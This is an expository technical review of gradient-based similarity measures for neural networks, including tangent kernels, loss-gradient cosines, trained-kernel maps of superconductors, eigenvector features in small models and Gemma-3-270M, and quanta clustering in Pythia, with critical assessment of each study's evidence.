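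Output gradients also determine how to combine positions in a convolutional network. The network applies the same weights at every position, so its gradient adds up the contributions from all positions. Two images can then have similar gradients even if the matching objects are in different places.

The kernel still depends on an arbitrary choice of how to write the weights. If a neuron sets negative values to zero, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output of the network unchanged, but it changes the gradients and therefore the kernel. Charpiat and colleagues note that natural gradients, which measure the size of a weight change differently, would remove this dependence.

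The kernel also counts some activations that don't currently affect the output. In the previous section's example, the output equals the second of two activations, so the outgoing weights are 0 and 1. The derivative with respect to each weight is the activation itself, even when the weight is 0. Including the bias, samples with activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have last-layer gradients (10, 1, 1) and (10, −1, 1). Their normalised similarity is 0.98, although the outputs are 1 and −1. The definition includes the first activation because a training step could make its weight nonzero. Weights in earlier layers that feed only this activation have zero gradient, so the objection to activation kernels applies less strongly to the network as a whole.

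### What equal gradients guarantee

Charpiat and colleagues prove that two samples with equal gradients have equal outputs if the last layer is linear and doesn't share weights, with or without a standard activation function after it. In the linear case, the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights is the list of activations entering that layer, so equal gradients mean equal activations and therefore equal outputs. A normalised kernel of exactly 1 is also enough to guarantee equal outputs. It means the gradients are parallel, and they must have the same length because the derivative with respect to the final bias is 1 for every sample. If no layer shares weights, samples with equal gradients also agree on every activation that affects the output. Samples with the same output can still have very different gradients.

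For normalised similarities k below 1, they derive the bound

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ C √(2(1 − k)),

where C depends on the network. In the two-activation example, k is 0.98 and the outputs differ by 2, so C has to be at least 10. Unless one knows C, a similarity of 0.98 doesn't establish that two outputs are close.

### Networks with several outputs

The alignment network predicts two numbers, a horizontal and a vertical displacement. A network with d outputs has d gradients per sample, so the comparison of two samples becomes a d-by-d matrix K(x, x′) whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢ(x)·gⱼ(x′). The smallest weight change that moves the outputs at x by εv, for some direction v, moves the outputs at x′ by

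ε K(x′, x) K(x, x)⁻¹ v.

The normalised version is K(x, x)^(−1/2) K(x, x′) K(x′, x′)^(−1/2). Charpiat and colleagues average its diagonal entries to get a single score between −1 and 1.

This score depends on the orientation of the outputs. Suppose pushing one patch's predicted displacement to the right pushes another's up by the same amount, and pushing the first up pushes the second to the left. The diagonal entries are then zero, so the score is zero too, even though the two predictions move together. Charpiat and colleagues give a variant that first applies the best-fitting rotation, under which this pair would score 1.

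### Finding and counting neighbours

Computing the similarity of one pair of patches took about half a second for a network with a few million weights, so Charpiat and colleagues sampled 3,045 patches and compared only a few of them with all the others. Neighbours with a similarity above 0.8 generally looked alike to a human viewer. One group had scattered houses and trees, another had car parks and wide roads, and a third had low vegetation and almost no buildings. Other sets of neighbours were harder to interpret. For one residential patch, the tangent kernel retrieved similar areas, while activations from a standard image network retrieved patches with no obvious resemblance. The researchers report that the activations sometimes did reasonably well but often didn't, and they give no overall score.

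Adding up a sample's normalised similarities to all the others gives an estimate of how many neighbours it has. To avoid computing every pair, one adds up the normalised gradients of the whole data set once, then takes the inner product of each sample's normalised gradient with the total. Estimating the number of neighbours this way for all 3,045 patches took under an hour.

To check the estimate, Charpiat and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce sine waves of different frequencies from 2,048 points on a circle. Doubling the frequency roughly halved the number of neighbours. A decrease is expected, because a faster wave requires the network to give different outputs to points that are closer together. Points where the wave bends sharply also had fewer neighbours.

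The neighbour count was harder to interpret on the building maps, where patches had more neighbours in the second round's network than in the first or third. The researchers suggest that training may have stopped before the average gradient reached zero, which would have raised all the similarities together. If so, a threshold such as 0.9 can mean different things in two networks, even with the same design and task.

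### Estimating how much noise averages out

The kernel also gives an equation for the averaging of label errors. Let ỹⱼ be the noisy label of sample j. When training with squared error has converged, the gradient of the total loss is zero, so Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − ỹⱼ) g(xⱼ) = 0. Taking the inner product with g(xᵢ) gives

Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − ỹⱼ) g(xⱼ)·g(xᵢ) = 0.

So around every training sample, the kernel-weighted average of the outputs equals the kernel-weighted average of the noisy labels. Let wⱼ be the kernel values g(xⱼ)·g(xᵢ), rescaled to sum to 1, and let "avg" be the average with these weights. Splitting each noisy label into the true label y and an error gives

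f(xᵢ) − avg(y) = avg(error) + (f(xᵢ) − avg(f)).

If the errors are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the first term on the right has a typical size of σ√(Σwⱼ²). The square root is the denoising factor, which equals 1 when a sample has no neighbours and 1/√N when the network treats all N samples as identical.

Charpiat and colleagues estimate a factor of 0.02, which would reduce an 18-pixel error to about 0.4 pixels. The second term averages 4.4 pixels, close to the final median error of 3.5. By these estimates, most of the remaining error comes from differences between a patch and its neighbours, and little comes from label noise.

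The estimate is weaker evidence than it looks. If it was computed on the 3,045 sampled patches, the lowest possible factor is 1/√3045, or 0.018. A factor of 0.02 would then mean that the weights are spread fairly evenly over the whole sample, and the average true label over so many patches may be far from the true label of any one patch. The estimate also makes the strong assumption that errors are independent. Up to ten patches came from each photograph, and a badly positioned source map could shift many of the outlines in a photograph in the same direction.

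The factor also does not explain why the rounds had different effects. It was about the same in every round, and Charpiat and colleagues infer that each round contributed equally. However, Girard and colleagues had found that the first round improved the outlines on average but made some worse, the second reduced the error more than threefold, and the third brought no significant improvement. If averaging had removed 98 per cent of the noise in the first round, little noise would have been left to remove in the second. An appendix to the later paper describes the need for several rounds as an open question.

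### Label noise in loss gradients

One could define a similar kernel from the gradients of the loss. Charpiat and colleagues argue against this, because the loss contains the label. For the squared error ½(f(x) − y)², the gradient of the loss is

(f(x) − y) g(x),

the residual (output minus label) times the output gradient. The inner product of two loss gradients is therefore the tangent kernel times both residuals. With a single output, normalising removes the sizes of the residuals but keeps their signs. Two identical patches have a normalised tangent kernel of 1, but if one label is slightly above the network's output and the other slightly below, their loss gradients have a cosine of −1. Once a network has learned what it can from noisy labels, the residuals are mostly noise, and so are these signs.

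Whether this is a flaw depends on what the kernel is for. The labels are irrelevant to whether a network can distinguish two inputs. But finding out which training samples pushed the network towards an answer requires the residuals, because two identical patches with opposite errors push it in opposite directions.

In a classifier, the residual r is a vector, the predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. If K(x, x′) compares the gradients of the class scores (the logits), the inner product of two loss gradients is rᵀK(x, x′)r′. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, work out the simplest case, a linear classifier without hidden layers. There the cosine of two loss gradients factorises as

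cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′).

Suppose a network with three classes gives each of two samples a probability of 0.8 for its labelled class and 0.1 for each of the others. If both samples belong to the first class, both residuals are (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and the first factor is 1. If the second sample belongs to the second class, its residual is (0.1, −0.2, 0.1) and the factor is −0.5. The cosine of loss gradients therefore favours pairs with the same label, regardless of how similar the inputs are.

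### Tests by class and subclass

Hanawa and colleagues wanted to know which similarity measure is best for explaining a classifier's prediction by showing the most similar training sample. They compared 14 measures on six data sets of images, text and tables, using logistic regression and small to medium-sized neural networks. For each test sample, they used the network's prediction as the label.

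They used three tests. The randomisation test ranks the training samples by their similarity to a test sample, first under the trained network and then under a network with random weights. A high correlation between the rankings means that the measure depends little on what the network has learned. The identical class test checks whether the most similar training sample belongs to the class that the network predicted for the test sample. The identical subclass test merges the original classes at random into two large ones, trains the network to distinguish only those two, and checks whether the most similar training sample comes from the same original class as the test sample.

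| Measure | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, cosine | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Last hidden layer, inner product | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Last hidden layer, cosine | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| All hidden layers, cosine | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Loss gradients, inner product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
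| Loss gradients, cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The last two columns give average success rates. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of loss gradients, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adopts it because of these tests. Measures without normalisation did badly because a few training samples had extremely long feature vectors, which made them score as most similar to test samples of many different classes. Normalising an influence function (an estimate of the effect of removing a training sample) raised its class score from 0.372 to 0.779.

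The subclass test is more informative than the near-perfect class score, because the residuals already contain the labels. Hanawa and colleagues found that the residuals alone did no better than chance on the subclass test, so the success there must come from the rest of the gradient. With two classes, a sample's loss gradient is a single number times the gradient of the difference between the two logits. For two samples with the same label, the cosine of their loss gradients therefore equals the normalised tangent kernel of that difference. So the subclass test supports the kernel of Charpiat and colleagues, although Hanawa and colleagues didn't include output gradients among their measures. The margin over activations is small, however. The cosine of activations over all hidden layers scored 0.738, against 0.753 for loss gradients, and both scores varied widely between data sets. The activation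 cosine failed the randomisation test, partly because its rankings on MNIST, the handwritten digits, had a correlation of 0.78 with those from random weights.

*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) tested output gradients directly, comparing the gradient of the predicted class's logit for the test sample with the gradient of the labelled class's logit for each training sample. On MNIST, the most similar training sample had the right class in 97.9 per cent of cases and the right subclass in 97.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a faster approximation scored 86.8 and 84.1 per cent. The labels help here too, because logits of different classes use different weights in the last layer, so that layer adds nothing to the similarity of samples from different classes.

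The same measure did very badly at finding wrong labels. Yolcu and colleagues changed some of the training labels and ranked the training samples by their total absolute similarity to the test set, hoping that mislabelled samples would come first. Output gradients scored 0.03, where a random ranking scores 0.5. The kernel did separate the mislabelled samples from the rest, but they had unusually low similarity to the test samples and so came almost entirely last. Reversing the list would have found nearly all of them. Another common way to find wrong labels uses each sample's similarity to itself. *dattri* (2024), a paper on a software library for data attribution, points out that this can't work with a cosine, which gives every sample a self-similarity of 1.

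Comparing either kind of gradient can take too much computation to be practical. With a standard 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10, Yolcu and colleagues needed more than an hour and a half to compare one test image with the training set. They then approximated the comparison by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it. This reduced the time to 0.016 seconds per image, after about 18 minutes of preparation and with over 5 gigabytes of additional memory. In *Neural Random Projection*, Savushkin, Benkovich and Golubev (2020) avoid gradient comparisons by training the network so that the activations in its last hidden layer are less correlated and keep more information about subclasses. They report competitive results, but the method changes how the network is trained, so it can't map a network that has already been trained.

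A more serious limitation of the class tests is that a similarity can score well without coming from the network, because the tests measure whether an explanation looks plausible. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) extends the identical class test to language-model fine-tuning data. On a set of safe and unsafe texts, GTE-Small, a general-purpose text embedding, matched the safety labels better than LoGra, which uses the gradients of the model under study.

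*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) compares gradient similarities with the effects of training samples, measured by training the finished model further. Both the inner product and the cosine of loss gradients did worse on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, where only one or two training samples had a substantial effect on a given prediction. On tables of numerical data, gradient-based scores agreed much better with the effects measured by further training than with the effect of removing one sample and retraining from scratch, with which they were nearly uncorrelated. The tangent kernel is also derived for one small step from the trained weights, so a high value is evidence about how the finished network would respond to more training, and much weaker evidence about how the two samples affected each other during the original training.

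## The trained tangent kernel: superconductors and grammar

Charpiat and colleagues computed the tangent kernel at a network's trained weights. The best-known theory of this kernel instead describes networks so wide that training leaves it unchanged, and a map made from an unchanged kernel can't show anything the network has learned.

### Why training changes the kernel

The tangent kernel appears in the equation for a single training step. If a network with one output trains on squared error, a small step of size η changes its output at any input x by approximately

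−η Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ),

where j runs over the training samples. Each training sample moves the output at x in proportion to its own error and its similarity to x. The kernel depends on the weights, so it can differ from one step to the next. However, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers. A very wide network has so many weights that each one needs to move only slightly to fit the data, so the gradients keep almost exactly their initial values, as *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) explains.

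*Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) emphasises that the kernel in this limit depends on the network's architecture and the inputs but not on the labels. Suppose two infinitely wide networks with the same architecture are trained on the same photographs, one to name the animals and the other to guess the time of day. They have the same tangent kernel, so a map made from it would contain no information about either task.

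A very narrow network behaves differently. An example is f(x) = v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), which has three weights, starting at v = 0.1 and w₁ = w₂ = 0. The gradients at the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are then (0, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0.1, −0.1), which are at right angles, so the normalised kernel is 0. Training the network to output 4 for both inputs brings v and w₁ to about 2 and leaves w₂ at 0. The gradients become (2, 2, 2) and (2, 2, −2), and the normalised kernel rises to 0.33. The trained network's output depends only on the first coordinate, and the two inputs, which differ only in the second, have become more similar.

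Long (2021), in *Properties of the After Kernel*, measured this change in ordinary image networks. He used the tangent kernel from different points in training in a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin in feature space. On photographs of cats and dogs, the support vector machine was much more accurate with the kernel from a trained convolutional network than with the kernel from the same network before training. Most of the improvement came in the first few epochs (passes through the training data). For much of training, the support vector machine made fewer test errors than the network the kernel came from. Training improved the kernel less for convolutional networks on handwritten digits, where the kernel was already good at the start.

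### Predicting superconductors with the network's own kernel

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance below a critical temperature, written Tc. Kaplan, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Based Superconductivity Prediction and Experimental Tests*, trained networks to predict Tc from a compound's formula, encoded as a list of 120 numbers that gives the share of each chemical element. The data cover 16,414 compounds from SuperCon, a database of measurements. About a quarter are recorded with a Tc of 0 kelvin (K) because they are not known to superconduct.

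Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026), in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, used the tangent kernel to find out which materials such a network treats as related. They first checked whether the kernel retains enough information to predict Tc, using kernel ridge regression. This method gives each training compound a coefficient αⱼ and predicts the Tc of a compound x as Σⱼ αⱼK(x, xⱼ). The coefficients solve

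(K + λI)α = y,

where K is the kernel matrix, y lists the measured temperatures and λ is a positive number that keeps the method from fitting every measurement error. The result is the same as a linear regression on the gradients with a penalty on large coefficients.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 2.11 K | 7.20 K |
| Regression with trained kernel | 2.24 K | 7.61 K |
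| Regression with untrained kernel | 21.7 K | 31.9 K |

Regression with the trained kernel is nearly as accurate as the network. Kaplan and colleagues take this as evidence that the kernel contains much of what the network learned. Regression with the untrained kernel does poorly, which suggests to them that the architecture alone doesn't provide this information.

The first result is not very surprising, because a linear regression on the gradients can exactly reproduce the output of a network with a linear last layer, given enough samples and a small enough λ. That output is a weighted sum of the activations entering the last layer, and those activations are themselves entries in the gradient. The regression may also rely on directions along which the gradients vary little, and these hardly affect distances on a map. Similar errors therefore don't show that compounds lie close together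 for reasons that matter to the prediction.

The untrained kernel is a weak baseline. The mean Tc is 17.5 K and no Tc is negative, so predicting 0 K for every compound would give a mean error of 17.5 K, lower than the untrained kernel's 21.7 K. A regression that does worse than a constant guess has probably overfitted, so some of the gap may come from the choice of λ. Kaplan, Zheng and colleagues list an error of 7.88 K for a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) that uses chemical properties of the elements.

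It is also unclear how well these errors reflect accuracy on new compounds, because the 2026 paper doesn't state which compounds it used for training and which for testing. In the 2024 experiments, a convolutional network had a mean error of 1.47 K on its training compounds and 3.21 K on the others. The 2.11 K in the table lies between the two.

### The map of materials

To make the map, Kaplan and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between unnormalised gradients, then applied classical multidimensional scaling. Two dimensions captured 92 per cent of the variance, and a third raised this to 95.3 per cent. Distances in the kernel mostly followed differences in composition before training, but after training many compounds with very different compositions had moved close together.

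One might expect a network with a single output to produce a map with few dimensions. *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (2020) found that, after training, the kernel's first eigenvector accounts for most of what its eigenvectors capture of the labels. Comparing the map's main axis with the predicted Tc would show whether the same is true here.

Kaplan and colleagues then divided the map into eight clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of eight centres and adjusts the centres to make the clusters compact. They named the clusters afterwards by looking at the 200 compounds closest to each centre. Several clusters matched well-known groups, including cuprates (superconductors built around copper and oxygen), iron-based superconductors and compounds that don't superconduct. Others had no dominant chemical family.

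They checked the clusters with silhouette scores. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, so it is close to 1 for a point in a tight, well-separated cluster and near 0 for a point on the border between two clusters. The eight clusters had average scores from 0.14 to 0.45. A score of 0.45 means that a is 55 per cent of b, and a score of 0.14 means that it is 86 per cent.

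These scores are low. The eight average 0.31, and points spread evenly over a plane, with no clusters, average about 0.3 when cut into equal squares. Because k-means always returns the number of clusters requested, the lowest-scoring ones may be arbitrary slices of a continuous cloud. The recognisable families have the higher scores, which makes those groups more credible. Still, a high score alone doesn't show that the network had to learn them. All cuprates contain copper and oxygen, so clustering the raw compositions might also group them together. Kaplan and colleagues don't report that comparison.

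The cluster names have a similar weakness. The 200 compounds nearest a cluster's centre show what its core contains, but not how many members of a family ended up in other clusters or how mixed the border is. The SuperCon formulas would allow a direct count, for example of the share of all copper-oxygen compounds that fall in the cuprate cluster.

### What gradient length does to the map

Because the map uses unnormalised distances, gradient length can outweigh direction. For example, of the gradients (1, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1), the first two point the same way but are 9 apart, while the first and third are at right angles but only 1.41 apart. Two compounds can therefore be far apart on the map just because the network's output is more sensitive to its weights at one of them. A minority of compounds with very long gradients could also account for much of the 92 per cent.

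For lists of neighbours, Kaplan and colleagues used a different measure, the squared distance divided by K(x, x) + K(x′, x′). In the example, this gives 0.80 for the first two gradients and 1 for the first and third, so the first two are now the closer pair. The measure still depends on length, since 1 minus the cosine would give 0 for the first two gradients, which are parallel. Two compounds can therefore be neighbours in the lists but not on the map.

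The most striking example in the lists is CeCoIn₅, a compound of cerium, cobalt and indium that superconducts below about 2 K. Its nearest neighbours were mostly the same compound with small substitutions. The next group included YbRh₂Si₂, a compound of ytterbium, rhodium and silicon. The two compounds share no elements, and nobody had given the network the information that both are heavy-fermion materials, in which electrons behave as if they were far heavier than usual.

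This could mean that the network found a physical relationship in the data, but its input format suggests another explanation. The convolutional network receives the 120 element shares as a rectangular picture, ordered by atomic number. With twelve elements in a row, as in the 10-by-12 layout of 2024, cerium (number 58) sits directly above ytterbium (number 70). A convolutional network combines neighbouring values, so this one may respond similarly to the two elements even before training. One could test this by checking whether the untrained kernel also makes the compounds neighbours. Kaplan and colleagues don't count how often heavy-fermion compounds appear in each other's lists, so it isn't clear whether the pair is typical.

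They also conclude from the same lists that the kernel captures chemical similarity beyond Tc, because measured temperatures varied by about 20 K in either direction among the closest neighbours of a cuprate with a Tc of about 80 K. But Charpiat and colleagues proved that equal gradients imply equal outputs, so compounds with a distance of almost zero must have similar predictions unless the constant in their bound is large. If the predictions are similar while the measurements differ by 20 K, the variation is prediction error or noise in the database. Plotting predicted temperatures next to the measured ones would show whether the predictions are similar.

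The squared length of the gradient at x, K(x, x), can be informative on its own. If every weight receives independent random noise of the same small size, the variance of the output at x is proportional to K(x, x). Kaplan and colleagues found that K(x, x) rose at the borders between well-identified clusters along one strip of the map, and they interpret it as uncertainty. But K(x, x) also affects where a compound lies on an unnormalised map, so its value and the compound's position are not independent measurements.

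### Eigenvectors as features

Clustering puts each sample in one group, although a sample can have several properties at once. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, looks for such properties in the eigenvectors of the tangent kernel matrix. ("NTK" stands for neural tangent kernel, and "empirical" means that it is computed from an actual network instead of the infinite-width limit.) An eigenvector ψ of an n-by-n kernel matrix contains one number per sample, so it can serve as a candidate feature, high for some samples and low for others. A new sample x gets the score Σᵢ ψᵢK(xᵢ, x). Kernel PCA centres the matrix and draws maps from the same kind of eigenvectors, whereas Lin compares the eigenvectors with known features.

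Lin's first test used a network whose solution researchers had already worked out. The network learns modular addition, in which two numbers a and b are added and the remainder is kept after division by a fixed number p. Lin used p = 29, so 20 and 15 give 6, and there are 841 possible pairs. She trained a network with one hidden layer on 70 per cent of them. The trained network represents a and b as waves, cos(2πka/p) and cos(2πkb/p) with their sine counterparts, for every frequency k from 1 to 14, and combines these into waves in a + b and a − b. This gives four families of Fourier features, each with 28 members.

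The kernel's largest eigenvalues fell into two blocks of 56, each the size of two families. Lin compared blocks with families by summing the squared inner products between their basis vectors, which gives 28 if the block contains the whole family. The first block scored 27.54 with the family for a, and the second scored 26.53 with the family for a + b, compared with about 1.8 for random directions.

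The timing helps separate the effects of learning from those of the architecture. The network shows grokking, in which it fits the training samples perfectly but fails on the test samples until its test accuracy suddenly rises, here between epochs 75 and 100. The second block's match with the waves in a + b started weak and improved smoothly, fastest near the beginning of that rise.

The first block, by contrast, already matched the waves in a and b before training. According to Lin, this is because the input marks a and b with separate 1s in a list of zeros, so the kernel for the first layer's weights is zero unless two pairs share a or b. At initialisation the kernel also treats all values of a and b roughly alike, and any kernel with this symmetry has waves as eigenvectors. The match in the first block therefore comes from the network's design and the data set. We can tell that the second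 block is different only by comparing it with an untrained network.

Lin repeated the test with a one-layer transformer, which uses only a few frequencies, determined by the random starting weights. She computed a separate kernel for each layer's weights because the layers' gradients differ greatly in size. In the main run, the network used two frequencies, and the leading eigenvectors matched the corresponding features with scores between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4. Four further runs gave less consistent matches. The weakest scores mostly came from runs that had not fully learned the task, including one with a test accuracy of 67 per cent.

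Some of these kernels are activation kernels in another form. The kernel for the final weight matrix is one, as it is for any linear last layer. Lin shows that the kernel for the second matrix of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately, is the inner product of the hidden activations times a constant. Analysing the activations directly would have given the same eigenvectors in both cases, so these matches don't show that gradients work better.

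### Grammar in Gemma-3-270M

The third test used Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google. Lin took 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. She chose 128 passages for each of eight parts of speech, requiring both the actual next word and the model's prediction to be that part of speech. Software also labelled the predicted words for six other properties, such as past tense and plural number.

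Lin estimates that a full table of gradients for 1,000 passages, 100 outputs and a model with 100 million weights would take up 40,000 gigabytes, far too much to store. She therefore used Lanczos iteration, which finds the leading eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying the kernel matrix by a vector, without constructing the matrix. She computed the top 25 eigenvectors at each of the 18 layers, using only the gradients for that layer's second MLP matrix.

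The comparison method was principal component analysis (PCA) of the model's activations, also with 25 directions per layer. For each grammatical property, Lin chose the best direction using half of the passages and tested it on the other half. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the property ranks above one without it, so random ranking would score 0.5.

| Property of the next word | Best kernel eigenvector | Best PCA direction |
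|---|---|---|
| Infinitive verb | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Noun | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Adverb | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Third person | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Plural | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Determiner ("the", "my") | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The kernel did better than PCA on 13 of the 14 properties, averaging 0.89 against 0.85. It also did better in 36 of 41 comparisons across three repetitions with new passages, so the advantage is small but fairly consistent.

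The source of the kernel's advantage over PCA is harder to determine. The PCA used the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result, while the kernel combines the MLP's hidden activations with their effect on the output. The advantage could come from the gradients or simply from more informative activations, and running PCA on the MLP's hidden activations would help to tell which. The test also concerns the word the model is about to predict, which favours a kernel that takes the output into account. Lin describes her results as correlational, since she didn't change the model along these directions to see whether its predictions changed.

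### Shortcuts among the top eigenvectors

The top eigenvectors may not correspond to the property that researchers wanted the network to learn. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere, such as a watery background behind most photographs of waterbirds. If the kernel stays constant during training, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ shrinks as exp(−ηλᵢt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time, so the network learns the directions with large eigenvalues first. The paper proves that, in linear networks, features shared by large clusters of samples have larger eigenvalues, which favours shortcuts when most training samples contain them. In an 18-layer image network, labels based on the shortcut matched the top eigenvectors better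 than the true labels did, though the average difference was only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result depended on the starting weights. In a network trained to distinguish cats from dogs on a set where most cats were dark, the shortcut labels matched better if training started from random weights, but the true labels matched better if the network had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains both animals.

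## Clustering loss gradients: next-token predictions in the Pile

The tangent kernel compares how a network's outputs depend on its weights, regardless of the correct answers. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, clustered samples by their loss gradients, which also depend on the correct answers. Their samples were single next-token predictions in the Pile, a large public collection of text. They hoped each cluster would correspond to one skill a language model had learned.

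### Discrete skills and a power law

As language models grow, their average loss falls along a smooth curve, but their performance on a particular task can jump suddenly. Michaud and colleagues try to explain both facts with what they call the Quantization Hypothesis. It assumes that models learn discrete skills or pieces of knowledge ("quanta"), that a model either has a given skill or lacks it, and that models learn the most useful skills first. It also assumes that the frequency with which predictions rely on each skill follows a power law. If one ranks the skills by frequency, a random token relies on skill k with probability

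pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1)).

Suppose each token relies on one skill, and learning any skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that rely on it. A model that has learned the n most frequent skills then has avoidable loss only on tokens that rely on other skills. The share of such tokens is the sum of pₖ over all k > n, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α). If every skill also takes up the same number of weights, the avoidable loss of a model with N weights falls as N^(−α). The average loss falls smoothly, even though each skill is learned suddenly, because it combines the effects of thousands of skills.

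Michaud and colleagues estimated α from Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the Pile. They left out the largest of the seven models, which didn't fit the trend, and got 0.083 from the other six. At that value, doubling the number of weights lowers the loss by about 6 per cent, and a plot of skill frequency against rank on logarithmic scales should have a slope of about −1.08. To check this slope, they needed a way to find the skills and count the tokens that rely on each.

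### From loss gradients to 400 clusters

Their method, quanta discovery from gradients, assumes that if a model uses the same internal module for two predictions, the two loss gradients will be similar on that module's weights and close to zero on the weights of irrelevant modules. For each token i, one computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss and divides it by its length. The inner products of all pairs of normalised gradients form a matrix of cosines cᵢⱼ. One then converts each cosine into an angular similarity,

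sᵢⱼ = 1 − arccos(cᵢⱼ)/π,

and applies spectral clustering to the resulting table.

The conversion removes negative values but keeps opposite and unrelated pairs distinct. Opposite gradients get 0, gradients at right angles get 0.5 and parallel gradients get 1. Unrelated tokens now have edges of weight 0.5 between them. This does little harm by itself, because adding the same weight to every edge leaves the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian unchanged.

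Michaud and colleagues used only the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million weights outside its embeddings (the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back), and 10,000 tokens from the Pile's test set. Even with a model this small, the similarity table took a few hours to compute on one GPU. They chose tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, which means the model gave the correct token a probability above 0.90. They reasoned that a model can't have a mechanism for predictions it gets wrong, and that very low loss makes reliance on a single skill more likely.

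They also removed many tokens that the model could predict by induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current text and copying what came next. These tokens were very common, and in early experiments the method had trouble grouping them together. This failure is significant because induction is one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models. If a shared mechanism reliably produced similar gradients, these tokens should have been among the easiest to group.

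Many, but not all, of the 400 clusters were coherent. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for a recognisable reason. One, for example, contained predictions of line breaks in text with a limited line length. A few clusters followed a more abstract rule, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, where the correct token differs from sample to sample. Michaud and colleagues judged coherence by reading the clusters and do not report how many were coherent.

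### How much the next token explains

Samples with the same next token could cluster together even if they don't share a skill. Michaud and colleagues left out the embedding gradients partly because these may reflect the input and output tokens more than the computation between them. But the next token also affects the gradients in every other layer through the residual (the predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the correct token's), just as class labels do in an image classifier.

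The residual has a negative entry for the correct token and positive entries for the others, which add up to the same size. Two residuals therefore have a cosine of at least 0.5 if their samples share the correct token and at most 0.5 if they don't. This bias towards shared tokens may also be why induction was difficult, since the same copying mechanism can produce any token.

The number-sequence cluster shows that the next token doesn't fully explain the clustering. Michaud and colleagues found another example in TinyStories-33M, a model trained on the children's stories that Lin later used. One of its clusters contained nouns that had already appeared in the story, such as "door", "wagon" and "letter". Another cluster contained "time" after "Once upon a", which one could find by comparing the texts alone. Comparing the clusters with groups that share a next token and the few preceding words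 could measure what the gradients add, but Michaud and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

### What the cluster sizes show

To test the power law, Michaud and colleagues repeated the clustering with many different numbers of clusters. For each run, they sorted the clusters by size and plotted size against rank on logarithmic scales. The slope of any one curve depends on the number of clusters, so they measured the slope of the envelope around all the curves. This slope was about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000, compared with the expected −1.08. They estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and considered the two values roughly compatible.

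They based this uncertainty partly on artificial data. They generated up to 1,000 groups of random vectors, with group sizes following a known power law, and added enough noise that the average cosine between two members of a group was only about 0.2. Clustering these vectors gave curves with a sag and a sudden drop like those from Pythia, and the estimated exponents were off by around 0.2. Heavy noise can therefore make a true power law produce curves like Pythia's, but the test doesn't show that only a power law would produce them.

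A second test used a small network trained on 500 subtasks whose frequencies had a slope of −1.4. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The method estimated the slope at about −1.1. If it had the same bias on Pythia, the true slope there would be about −1.5, which is further from the prediction.

The sample is also small for this purpose. With 10,000 tokens, the cluster at rank 1,000 can have at most ten members. A simpler explanation for a slope near −1 is that word frequencies in ordinary text fall with rank at about that rate (Zipf's law). If most clusters each consist of predictions of a single next token, their sizes may partly reflect how common those tokens are. The measured slope is therefore weak support for the hypothesis.

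### Frequency and difficulty

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the discovered clusters often don't correspond to interpretable skills, and that the hypothesis treats skills as independent when some may build on others. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, revise the hypothesis to allow for this. They start from the fact that a small training step of size η lowers the loss on sample x by approximately

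η g(x)·ḡ,

where g(x) is the sample's loss gradient and ḡ is the average gradient over the data. This is η times the average of the unnormalised loss-gradient kernel between x and all samples. Samples that rely on the same missing skill therefore help one another, and the model learns widely used skills sooner.

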